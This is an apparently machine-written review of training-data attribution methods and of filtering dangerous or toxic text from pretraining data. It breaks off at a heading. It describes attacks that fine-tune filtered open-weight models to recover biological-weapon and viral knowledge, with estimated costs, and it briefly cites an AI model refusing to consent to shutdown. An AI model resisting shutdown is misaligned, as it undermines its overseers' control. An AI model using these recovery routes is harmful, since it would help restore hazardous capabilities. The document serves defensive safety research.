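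For a model with a single weight $\theta$, trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the mean, 4, and the Hessian of the average loss is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$, so the formula predicts that removing it will change $\theta$ by $-6/4 = -1.5$. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives a mean of 2, a change of $-2$. The estimate has the right sign but is a quarter too small, because it assumes that the curvature of the summed loss stays at 4 after the removal, when it falls to 3.

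With a million examples, this error would be negligible for a single removal, but it grows with the share of the data removed. If both 3 and 10 are removed, the estimated change is $-1.25$ and the true change is $-2.5$. This is a concern for filtering because a slice can be a tiny share of a corpus and still contain most of the text on its subject.

For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have $10^{18}$ entries. Koh and Liang used a procedure that needs only the Hessian's products with vectors, so they didn't have to write out the full matrix. They tested the method on a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retrained the model, and found that the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. But logistic regression suits the formula unusually well, since its loss has a single minimum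 and training can reach it. Large neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

### TRAK and the test of real retraining

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, dealt with this by replacing the network with a simpler model that behaves similarly near the trained weights. Their method has five steps:

1. Approximate the network's output as a linear function of its weights. The network then acts like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, one for each example.
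2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it from millions or billions of numbers to a few thousand, while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients.
3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of removing an example from a logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several models trained on random subsets of the data, to smooth out differences between seeds.
5. Set small scores to zero, because a prediction usually depends on few examples.

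Step 3 gives training example $i$ the score $\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i)$ for an output $z$, where $\phi(z)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients for $z$ and example $i$, $\Phi$ stacks the shortened gradients for the whole training set, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer on example $i$. This has the same form as the influence formula, with $\Phi^\top\Phi$ in place of the Hessian.

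Shortening the gradients too much makes TRAK's ranking less accurate. In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK's top-ranked helpful example matched the true one in 68% of cases with gradients of length 1,350, but in 26% with length 450.

Researchers adapting TRAK to diffusion models have to choose a different output to explain, because an image generator has no single right answer. An obvious choice is the denoising loss, averaged over several noise levels. Journey-TRAK instead attributes individual steps of the generation process, which can separate the training examples that shaped an image's layout from those that shaped its details. D-TRAK replaces the loss with another function of the network's output, a choice supported more by experiments than by theory.

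Park and colleagues also proposed the linear datamodelling score, which checks such methods against real retraining. They drew 100 random subsets, each containing half the training set, trained five models on each, and averaged the five models' outputs for every test example. The attribution method predicts the output for a subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the 100 subsets, averaged over 2,000 test examples. TRAK scored about as well as a method that fits its scores directly to the results of thousands of retrained models, and on average it needed less than a hundredth of the computation.

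A high score is good evidence that a method predicts the results of retraining, but it has two limitations for planning a filter. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a method could order the subsets correctly and still be wrong about how much the behaviour changes. Each random half also contains about half the text on any subject, so the test doesn't measure the effect of removing all of it.

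*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the final output with respect to the weight of each training example, by working backwards through every training step. This avoids the Hessian. When random 1% subsets were removed from the instruction-tuning data of Gemma-2B, a small language model, the method's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the results of retraining, while existing methods did no better than guessing. On a small image classifier, the correlations were 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the existing methods.

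MAGIC holds the initial weights and data order fixed, so it measures how the data affected one particular model. A developer deciding whether to filter the next model's data would need to average over seeds. Measuring each behaviour also takes about as much compute as another training run, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), although the result then gives predictions for every possible subset of the data. This could suit filtering quite well, because a developer can choose a single score, such as the average on a weapons test, and compare the effects of removing many different slices. But the published language-model result comes from removing a random 1% of fine-tuning data, so it is weak evidence about removing a whole subject from pretraining data.

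### Influence at the scale of pretraining

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to a model with 52 billion parameters by approximating the Hessian one layer at a time, a technique called EK-FAC. In the paper's best-known example, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay, and another top passage described a man close to death in a desert.

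This suggests that larger models draw on more abstract similarities, and that the refusal imitates stories. The evidence is indirect, though, because a fine-tuned assistant wrote the refusal, while Grosse and colleagues computed influence for pretrained models and searched only part of the corpus. They also acknowledge that in large networks their formula approximates a smaller adjustment than full retraining, in which the loss on one example changes while penalties keep the model's weights and outputs close to where they were. The method could therefore miss examples that helped a whole ability form early in training.

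In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the full pretraining corpus, 160 billion tokens, of a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TrackStar, stores a shortened gradient for each of 365 million passages, which takes 87 terabytes. It also rescales the gradients so that long or unusual passages don't dominate the ranking.

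Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a keyword-search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query. BM25 put a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts tested, against 51.5% for TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one extra step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 points on average, and BM25's by 0.83. The passages that state a fact are therefore often not the ones that most raise the probability of the right answer. Many of TrackStar's passages mention only one of the two entities in the fact, or strengthen a general guess, such as the association between a type of name and a country.

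The extra training step can stand in for retraining and uses less compute, but it measures something different. Training a finished model on a passage may change it little because the model has already learned the content, yet removing every such passage before training began could have a large effect.

Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence functions against their own ablations. They took only the behaviours that disappeared when they removed a slice of the training data, and tested whether influence functions would find that slice. For the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the top ten results came from the removed slice for the easiest grammatical pattern, but at most 30% did for the hardest. For facts, the figure never exceeded 35%. Many of the other results were loosely relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for a test of "the boy hurt himself". A filter built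 from these rankings would miss much of the responsible text and remove a lot of other material.

Attribution is harder when many documents teach the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. When a single document taught each fact, the attribution method TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it recovered less than 10%, and the recall of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Documents that imitated the wording of the question but described something else reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero.

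The usual loss, $-\ln p$, is part of the cause. Its gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, so a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence contributes a hundredth of what it would without that factor. Most methods then combine the scores of all the tokens in a document, which dilutes the scores of the few that carry the fact. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, and recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. These fixes are promising, but the invented facts are simpler than most of what a safety filter has to remove.

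### Matching text to its source

A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that also appears in the model's responses. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's open models, whose training data comes to 4.6 trillion tokens. The developers sort every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so that the program can find any phrase quickly. For each response, the program finds the longest stretches that appear word for word in the data and keeps those with the least common wording. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them with BM25. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

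If a model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a user can open the training pages that contain those words and judge whether the pages are reliable. The match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model would have written something else without those pages. Thousands of other pages may state the same fact in different words, and the model might have put a common phrase together even if it had never seen it whole. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output.

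A word-for-word search can also miss a document that shaped an output if the two share no long phrase. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) gives a simple example. Renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks it into short fragments that appear in many files, and OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first. A word-for-word search could likewise miss the source of a dangerous protocol that a model has paraphrased.

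### Gender bias in LAION-400M and in image models

For image models, the most detailed comparison of training data with model behaviour concerns gender. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran a person detector over the 376 million images they could still download. After discarding very small figures, they were left with about 200 million people in 107.5 million images. To label perceived gender, they had three vision-language models classify a sample of three million people. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 cases, nearly all of which the three models had labelled unanimously. In a check of 648 images, the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender when human annotators found the picture unclear.

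The team then took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it whose images showed only men or only women, and calculated the share showing women. They compared this share with two models:

- **Stable Diffusion.** They generated up to 500 pictures per word from a plain prompt, aiming for 100 that showed exactly one person of clear gender, and calculated the share of women.
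- **CLIP.** They measured whether a word's embedding was closer on average to those of pictures of women or of men.

Across the words, the share of women in the data predicted 63–64% of the variation in Stable Diffusion's output. For CLIP, it predicted 57–71%, depending on the test images. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as the data predicting 60–70% of gender bias.

The percentage in that summary is an $R^2$, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. If a model doubled every imbalance in its data, the points would still lie on a line and $R^2$ would be 100%. The statistic therefore measures how well the data predict which words lean male or female, and by how much relative to one another. It does not measure what share of the bias would vanish if the data were balanced.

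The team also did not retrain any model on changed data. The Stable Diffusion versions they tested were trained on parts of LAION-5B, which probably resembles LAION-400M but is a different dataset. Their text encoder came from a version of CLIP that OpenAI had trained on private data. If that data was skewed in the same direction, some of the correlation would remain even if the captioned images were balanced.

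The remaining 30–40% could have several causes. A word may acquire a gender association indirectly, by appearing near other words that have one. Training may also distort frequencies, although allowing a curved relationship raised $R^2$ by only one to three points. The unexplained part may still come from data, because the analysis counts only direct co-occurrence in one corpus. Results for race were inconclusive because too few captions combined the tested words with images of people who were not white.

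In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) examined whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalances in its training data. For each of 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in training images with the share in generated ones. Amplification is how much further the generated share is from 50% than the training share. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones, amplification is $|10-50| - |25-50| = 15$ percentage points.

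With plain prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", average amplification was 12.57 points. But these prompts never mention gender, while 59.5% of the training captions do, and caption writers tend to mention it when it is unusual. For example, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that stated the gender, against 30% for male mechanics. A user who types only "mechanic" is therefore asking for something closer to the captions that leave gender out, and those images are more male. Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison progressively fairer:

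| Training captions used for comparison | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions naming the occupation | Plain | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words | Plain | 8.66 |
| Those worded most like the prompts | Plain | 6.76 |
| Worded like the prompts and without gender words | Plain | 4.35 |
| Random captions naming the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |
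| Only those without gender words | The captions themselves | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 understates what the model adds, because many of those prompts state the gender and the model only has to follow them. The 2.05 is a better guide to what it adds when the prompt doesn't specify gender. Most of the apparent amplification thus comes from comparing prompts with training captions that are written differently. People who type plain prompts still get the more skewed pictures, so a developer might reduce the problem by rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest.

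### Why no single percentage is due to data

Even with unlimited retraining, nobody could divide a model's harmful output into a share due to each part of the corpus and a share due to everything else, because the parts interact. Suppose a model can give a dangerous instruction if it has seen either of two documents. Removing one document changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero, yet removing both eliminates the behaviour. If the model instead needs both documents, as an image model may need two separately learned concepts to compose an illegal picture, removing either one eliminates the behaviour, so each has an effect of 100% and the total is 200%.

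Shapley values, a method from game theory, make the shares add up to 100% by averaging each document's contribution over every order in which the documents could be added. In both cases, each document receives 50%. That may be a fair way to divide credit, but it doesn't show that filtering one document prevents the behaviour in the second case and not in the first, which is what a developer most needs to know.

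The answer also depends on what replaces the removed data. A developer who deletes a hateful caption can delete the image too, write a neutral caption for it, or replace the pair with an unrelated one, and each choice produces a different model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) treats deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same influential examples as separate interventions, and cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of such changes in language models.

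The measured effect of removing a slice of training data also depends on when researchers measure it. Removal may greatly reduce what a base model can do but hardly change how the finished product behaves, because refusal training already blocks most of the relevant requests. The effect becomes visible again if someone later fine-tunes the refusals away. The useful figure for a filtering decision is therefore the change in a particular score when a developer replaces one named slice with another, measured with and without the later safeguards.

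## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues measured such a change for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They tested their filtered and unfiltered models with and without circuit breaking, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. Their results are the main evidence that filtering can protect an open-weight model. Later work has improved on their filtering method but also shown how easily an attacker with the right data can undo its effects.

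### From keyword list to filtered corpus

Running a neural network over hundreds of millions of documents is expensive, and few of them have anything to do with dangerous biology. The team therefore designed a filter with two stages:

1. **A keyword blocklist.** Llama 3.3 70B, a language model, extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A program then looked for these terms in every training document and passed any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents.
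2. **A classifier.** The remaining documents go to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell threat-related biology from ordinary biology and general text. The filter drops documents that score above a threshold.

A full run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs. The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training a model.

The strong filter skipped the second stage, the classifier, and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. A weaker filter also used only the keyword list on the pretraining data, but it added the classifier for the midtraining data, where it dropped 4.96% of documents.

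Filtering out dangerous knowledge also removes a lot of harmless text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite a precision of 44% at 98% recall for the biology filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, so more than half of the flagged documents were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues regard this as an engineering problem that better classifiers can solve.

### What the filtered models had not learned

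The proxy test, WMDP-Bio, has a serious flaw. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gives 46%, with no knowledge of biology. They had trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on the original test, which is only four points more.

They made two repaired versions. For the first, they had three other language models answer from the options alone and discarded the questions that these models could still get right, which left 868. The second version has 1,076 questions. The program measures the probability the model gives to each answer separately, corrected for length, so the model never sees the options together.

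The filtered models scored about as well as chance on the second version. On the first, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking lowered scores further. The second version is probably the better measure of missing knowledge, because a model can't raise its score by comparing the options.

The team checked for side effects using tests of common sense and reading comprehension, along with MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, from which they excluded the four biomedical subjects. Filtering caused no apparent loss on any of these tests. Standard benchmarks may still miss some damage, since the strong filter removed about one document in twelve and the unfiltered model was already weaker than other open models of its size.

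### Attacks on the weights and through the prompt

To simulate an attacker who teaches a model the missing subject, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for two passes over the threat-related documents from which they had drawn the blocklist. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as models with post-training safeguards.

Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could accidentally remove this kind of safeguard.

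Still, 10,000 steps is large only compared with earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware and skill to run thousands more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in computing if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. The protection therefore depends mostly on how hard that dataset is to obtain.

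Filtering did less well against attacks through the prompt. Circuit breaking gave better protection than filtering when the prompt contained 16 solved example questions, and the difference was greatest when the prompt contained the answer itself. For the test with paper abstracts, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions that a non-expert would find easy with the abstract and hard without it. Circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstract, but it no longer did so after the team also fine-tuned them.

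In a closed-weight model, the ability to use supplied text could be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use research (research with both beneficial and harmful applications) for trusted users only. With open weights, the provider can't control what anyone puts in the prompt.

### Anthropic's weapons experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that both models trained on the same number of documents. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the wider benchmark that includes WMDP-Bio, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Since chance is 25%, the share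 of the original ability that remained was

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67.$$

Filtering therefore removed 33% of the part of the score above chance. If the two margins are independent standard errors, that figure is uncertain by about five or six percentage points either way. At the same filter setting, the team found no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose.

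The effect is real but modest, and the experiment had little knowledge to remove. The unfiltered model scored well below the 46% achievable on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much filtering would lower the score of a model that could otherwise answer most of the questions. Chen and colleagues also left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

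Their comparison of filters may be more useful to other developers. They built six classifiers and tested most of them on synthetic documents, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model they fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after the smaller model. This two-step filter failed completely, as the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The smaller classifier alone produced the 33% reduction.

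Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones they used for testing. A developer who chose a filter by its F1 score would have picked the wrong one, and only an ablation showed this.

### Filtering single tokens

Useful and dangerous material often appear in the same document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from short phrases in English web pages. A document filter would have had to discard each of those pages to remove a few words. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead, in one of two ways:

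- **Loss masking** leaves the unwanted tokens in the text but excludes them from the loss. The model can still use them as context for later words, but gets no training in predicting them.
- **Removal** also replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. This is more thorough, but it leaves gaps in the text around it.

Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead, while preserving related knowledge such as biology. They call medicine the forget domain and the related knowledge the retain domain, following work on unlearning.

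Labelling tokens by hand would take far too long, so the researchers began with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down another model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to a recognisable kind of text. Claude models described the features of an autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and picked out the medical ones, of which about 600 remained after a quality check. A program labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above the mean. It then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any medical activation, to catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

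This procedure was too expensive to run on the full corpus, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions because only context shows whether "virus" means a disease or a computer program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, a bigger model.

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they measured the loss on medical text and calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The largest model trained with token removal was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

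Rathi and Radford increased model size and data together, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model with roughly 330 million parameters, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to one with about 21 million. The smallest model they trained was well above 21 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending their curve beyond the data.

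Loss may also exaggerate the benefit, because token filtering acts on it most directly. A model that never has to predict medical words will give them very low probabilities, even if it has picked up some medicine indirectly. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested the largest models on questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, models scored near chance after either kind of filtering. In free-form answers to health questions, token filtering reduced correctness to a tenth of the unfiltered model's level or less, while document filtering had a milder effect.

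Token removal was also harder to undo. Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards random values. An attacker fine-tuning on medical papers needed 13 times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo RMU. The ratio was 3 for loss masking and 1.5 for document filtering. Undoing token removal therefore took about nine times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering, a clear advantage but much smaller than the ratio of 7,000 to 30.

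When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold and training a larger model on the remaining text, but the lower threshold also removes more harmless text.

After brief refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase on other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtering could in principle make refusals harder to teach, because the model knows less about what it should refuse, but Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxicity, because toxic text is mostly made of ordinary words.

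### Routing unwanted text into removable weights

Every filter misses something. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others introduced in 2024, tries to limit the damage from text that a classifier fails to label. The developer reserves part of the network for the unwanted subject, directs what the model learns about it into that part, and deletes the part after training. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, with three rules:

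- **For text labelled as unwanted**, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- **For text confidently labelled as harmless**, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- **For all other text**, every weight can change.

Under the third rule, unlabelled text on the unwanted subject still mostly changes the reserved weights once they have begun to specialise. This effect is known as absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the remaining weights, whereas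 a filter that missed the same text would have let all of it through.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to bring the loss back to the unfiltered model's level, compared with 13 million after RMU. Data filtering was about as resistant, requiring 85 to 92 million tokens depending on how strict the filter was. The advantage of their method over filtering was that, for a given loss on other subjects, the model had learned less biology. It needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general ability.

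*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every subject, and the provider can keep a subject's modules for trusted users and delete them for everyone else. With four subjects, a single training run gives 16 possible combinations, while filtering would need a separate run for each combination.

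Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They scored each model by how far through training the unfiltered model was when it reached the same loss. When all the data was labelled, GRAM and filtering did about equally well at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When only half was labelled, GRAM averaged 0.60 on the removed subjects, meaning that its loss matched the unfiltered model's 60% of the way through training. Filtering averaged 0.85 because it had to treat the unlabelled half as ordinary text.

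These results make GRAM attractive when labels are incomplete, but give less reason to replace a filter that already works well. Nobody has yet tested how well the modules work after post-training. Some abilities may also be too closely connected to separate, which would limit any form of filtering. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

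### Training against the removed text

A developer can use the documents that filtering removes to make the model worse at predicting such text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) do this with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss. They removed the most medical 20% of a web corpus and trained on the rest as usual. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one gradient ascent step on documents from the most medical 5%.

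Their largest model had about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned each version on medical papers from PubMed until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on other PubMed papers:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

Recovering the filtered knowledge took 20 times as much fine-tuning with DETER as with document filtering. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model. General loss hardly changed. Performance on biology worsened more, though less than under token filtering at the largest model size.

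The separation between medicine and biology depended on keeping separate running records of recent gradients, which training programs use to smooth each update. When the two kinds of step shared one record, the model became drastically worse at biology, and a few steps of fine-tuning reversed most of the extra damage to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi therefore keep a separate record for each kind of step.

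Every method still failed within the range of attacks tested, and 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. DETER increases the number of tokens an attack needs, but at this scale an attack needs very few to begin with.

### A test on viral proteins

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from text. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations, and those predictions could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers typically release the models with open weights, and some have left viral data out of the training set as a precaution.

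Maiwald and colleagues tested this precaution by training models from the widely used ESM-2 family, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They removed varying amounts of viral data, from only the proteins of human-infecting viruses to all viral proteins and their close relatives. One test compared the models' ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements. With all viral proteins removed, the largest model's rank correlation fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 viral experiments but stayed about the same for non-viral proteins. Retroviruses accounted for most of the drop.

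Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79, and smaller models cost less. The sequences are mostly public, unlike expert text on biological weapons. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone does not make protein models safe, and that restricting access to the models or the data may also be necessary. They found some support for controlling the data, because models trained without certain viral families mostly failed to make up for the missing data by learning from other families.

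### Why the cost of relearning varies so much

The amount of fine-tuning that undoes a filter differs enormously between these experiments:

| Experiment | Largest model | Removed subject | Fine-tuning data | Test of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Threat-related biology | Up to about 300 million tokens | Answers to questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85–92 million | Loss on Wikipedia articles |
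| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million | Loss on medical papers |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | Loss on viral proteins |

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Glarou and Jaggi's models had learned from web pages, while the attacker trained them on scientific papers and measured the loss on similar papers. Some of the rapid improvement probably came from adapting to how such papers are written. On medical questions, their DETER model still did worse than the document-filtered model at the end of an attack that continued well past the point where the losses matched. So 0.1 million tokens is a poor estimate of how much text it takes to teach a model medicine.

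*Deep Ignorance* gave its models harder tests of knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a different attack might work better than theirs. Its figure, like any other of this kind, shows only how long a defence lasted against the attacks that someone tried.

### From small models to frontier models

All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, the most capable commercial ones. The main reason for optimism is that filtering had a larger effect in larger models, whether it removed medical text, GRAM's four subjects or viral proteins. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text. Larger models learn more that is specific to a subject, and filtering removes the text they would learn this from.

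However, this trend describes the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, which can widen while both improve. From the smallest protein model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered version and by 0.071, about a third as much, for a version trained without viral proteins. Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do, so a developer needs to know how capable the filtered model is, as well as how far it trails an unfiltered one.

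A filter also misses more text in a larger corpus. If 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus is about a dangerous subject and a filter catches 98% of it, 300 million tokens remain, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The comparison is rough, since the remaining text would be scattered among trillions of other tokens and might contain little that is useful. But larger models also learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective beyond some model size, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that remain. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

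Casper and colleagues conclude from existing work that filtering seems durable for entire scientific or engineering domains, but not for some narrower scientific topics. It is also unclear how well filtering could separate offensive hacking from defensive security work, because the two use much of the same knowledge. Medicine and general biology may therefore be easier test cases than some of the subjects developers worry about most.

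Frontier models are also much better at using text that a user or a search tool gives them, so such text is likely to become a bigger weakness of filtering. O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. Aggressive filtering may work for a while, he writes, but "it won't hold up as model capabilities improve". He argues that open-weight developers need methods that also stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt, and that finding them will take new science.

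Developers of large models filter their training data but publish little about the results. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. According to Casper and colleagues, one team found that this filtering was ineffective. This is closer to a test on a frontier model than any of the experiments above, but it is hard to tell whether filtering itself failed or only OpenAI's use of it, because model documentation often omits how much data a company removed and how much compute it spent on filtering. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily afford such experiments but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

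## Filtering toxic text and text about misbehaving AI

Insults and threats are much more common on the web than instructions for growing pathogens, and a model needs no expertise to produce them. Researchers usually measure them with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. It estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning roughly rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Like the hate-speech classifier in the LAION audit, it makes uneven errors, and it tends to overestimate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority, such as "I'm a gay man".

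### Toxic output and the ability to recognise it

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) split 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and had five language models continue each first half 25 times. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the harmless openings and 88% of the toxic ones. About 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from offensive sections of Reddit.

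The team then tried to make GPT-2's output less toxic. Training it further on about 150,000 non-toxic documents cut the 48% to 23%, while blocking a list of swear words only cut it to 43%. A method called PPLM, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes, reached 17%. However, PPLM was sampled only ten times per prompt, which gave it fewer chances to produce toxic text, and it took 14 seconds for each continuation instead of 0.2. The results of the extra training suggested that data matter a great deal, but they didn't show what filtering would do, because GPT-2 had already learned from the toxic text.

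Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, as part of a larger study in which they trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently selected text. They removed documents above various Perspective scores, from 0.95 down to 0.3. Filtering reduced toxic output, but the filtered models did worse on question answering. They were also worse at identifying toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task, which matters to any company that wants to use a model for content moderation.

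Quality filters had the opposite effect. A classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia and books improved performance on most tasks but made the models more toxic. Toxic text is not necessarily low quality, and in one of the two corpora the books were the most toxic documents and also among the best written. A developer who filters only for quality may therefore need to do more to reduce toxicity later.

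This kind of filtering is still routine. Reflection removed NSFW text and sensitive personal data from the corpus for its Beam model, and plans to add more specific filters for individual harms.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

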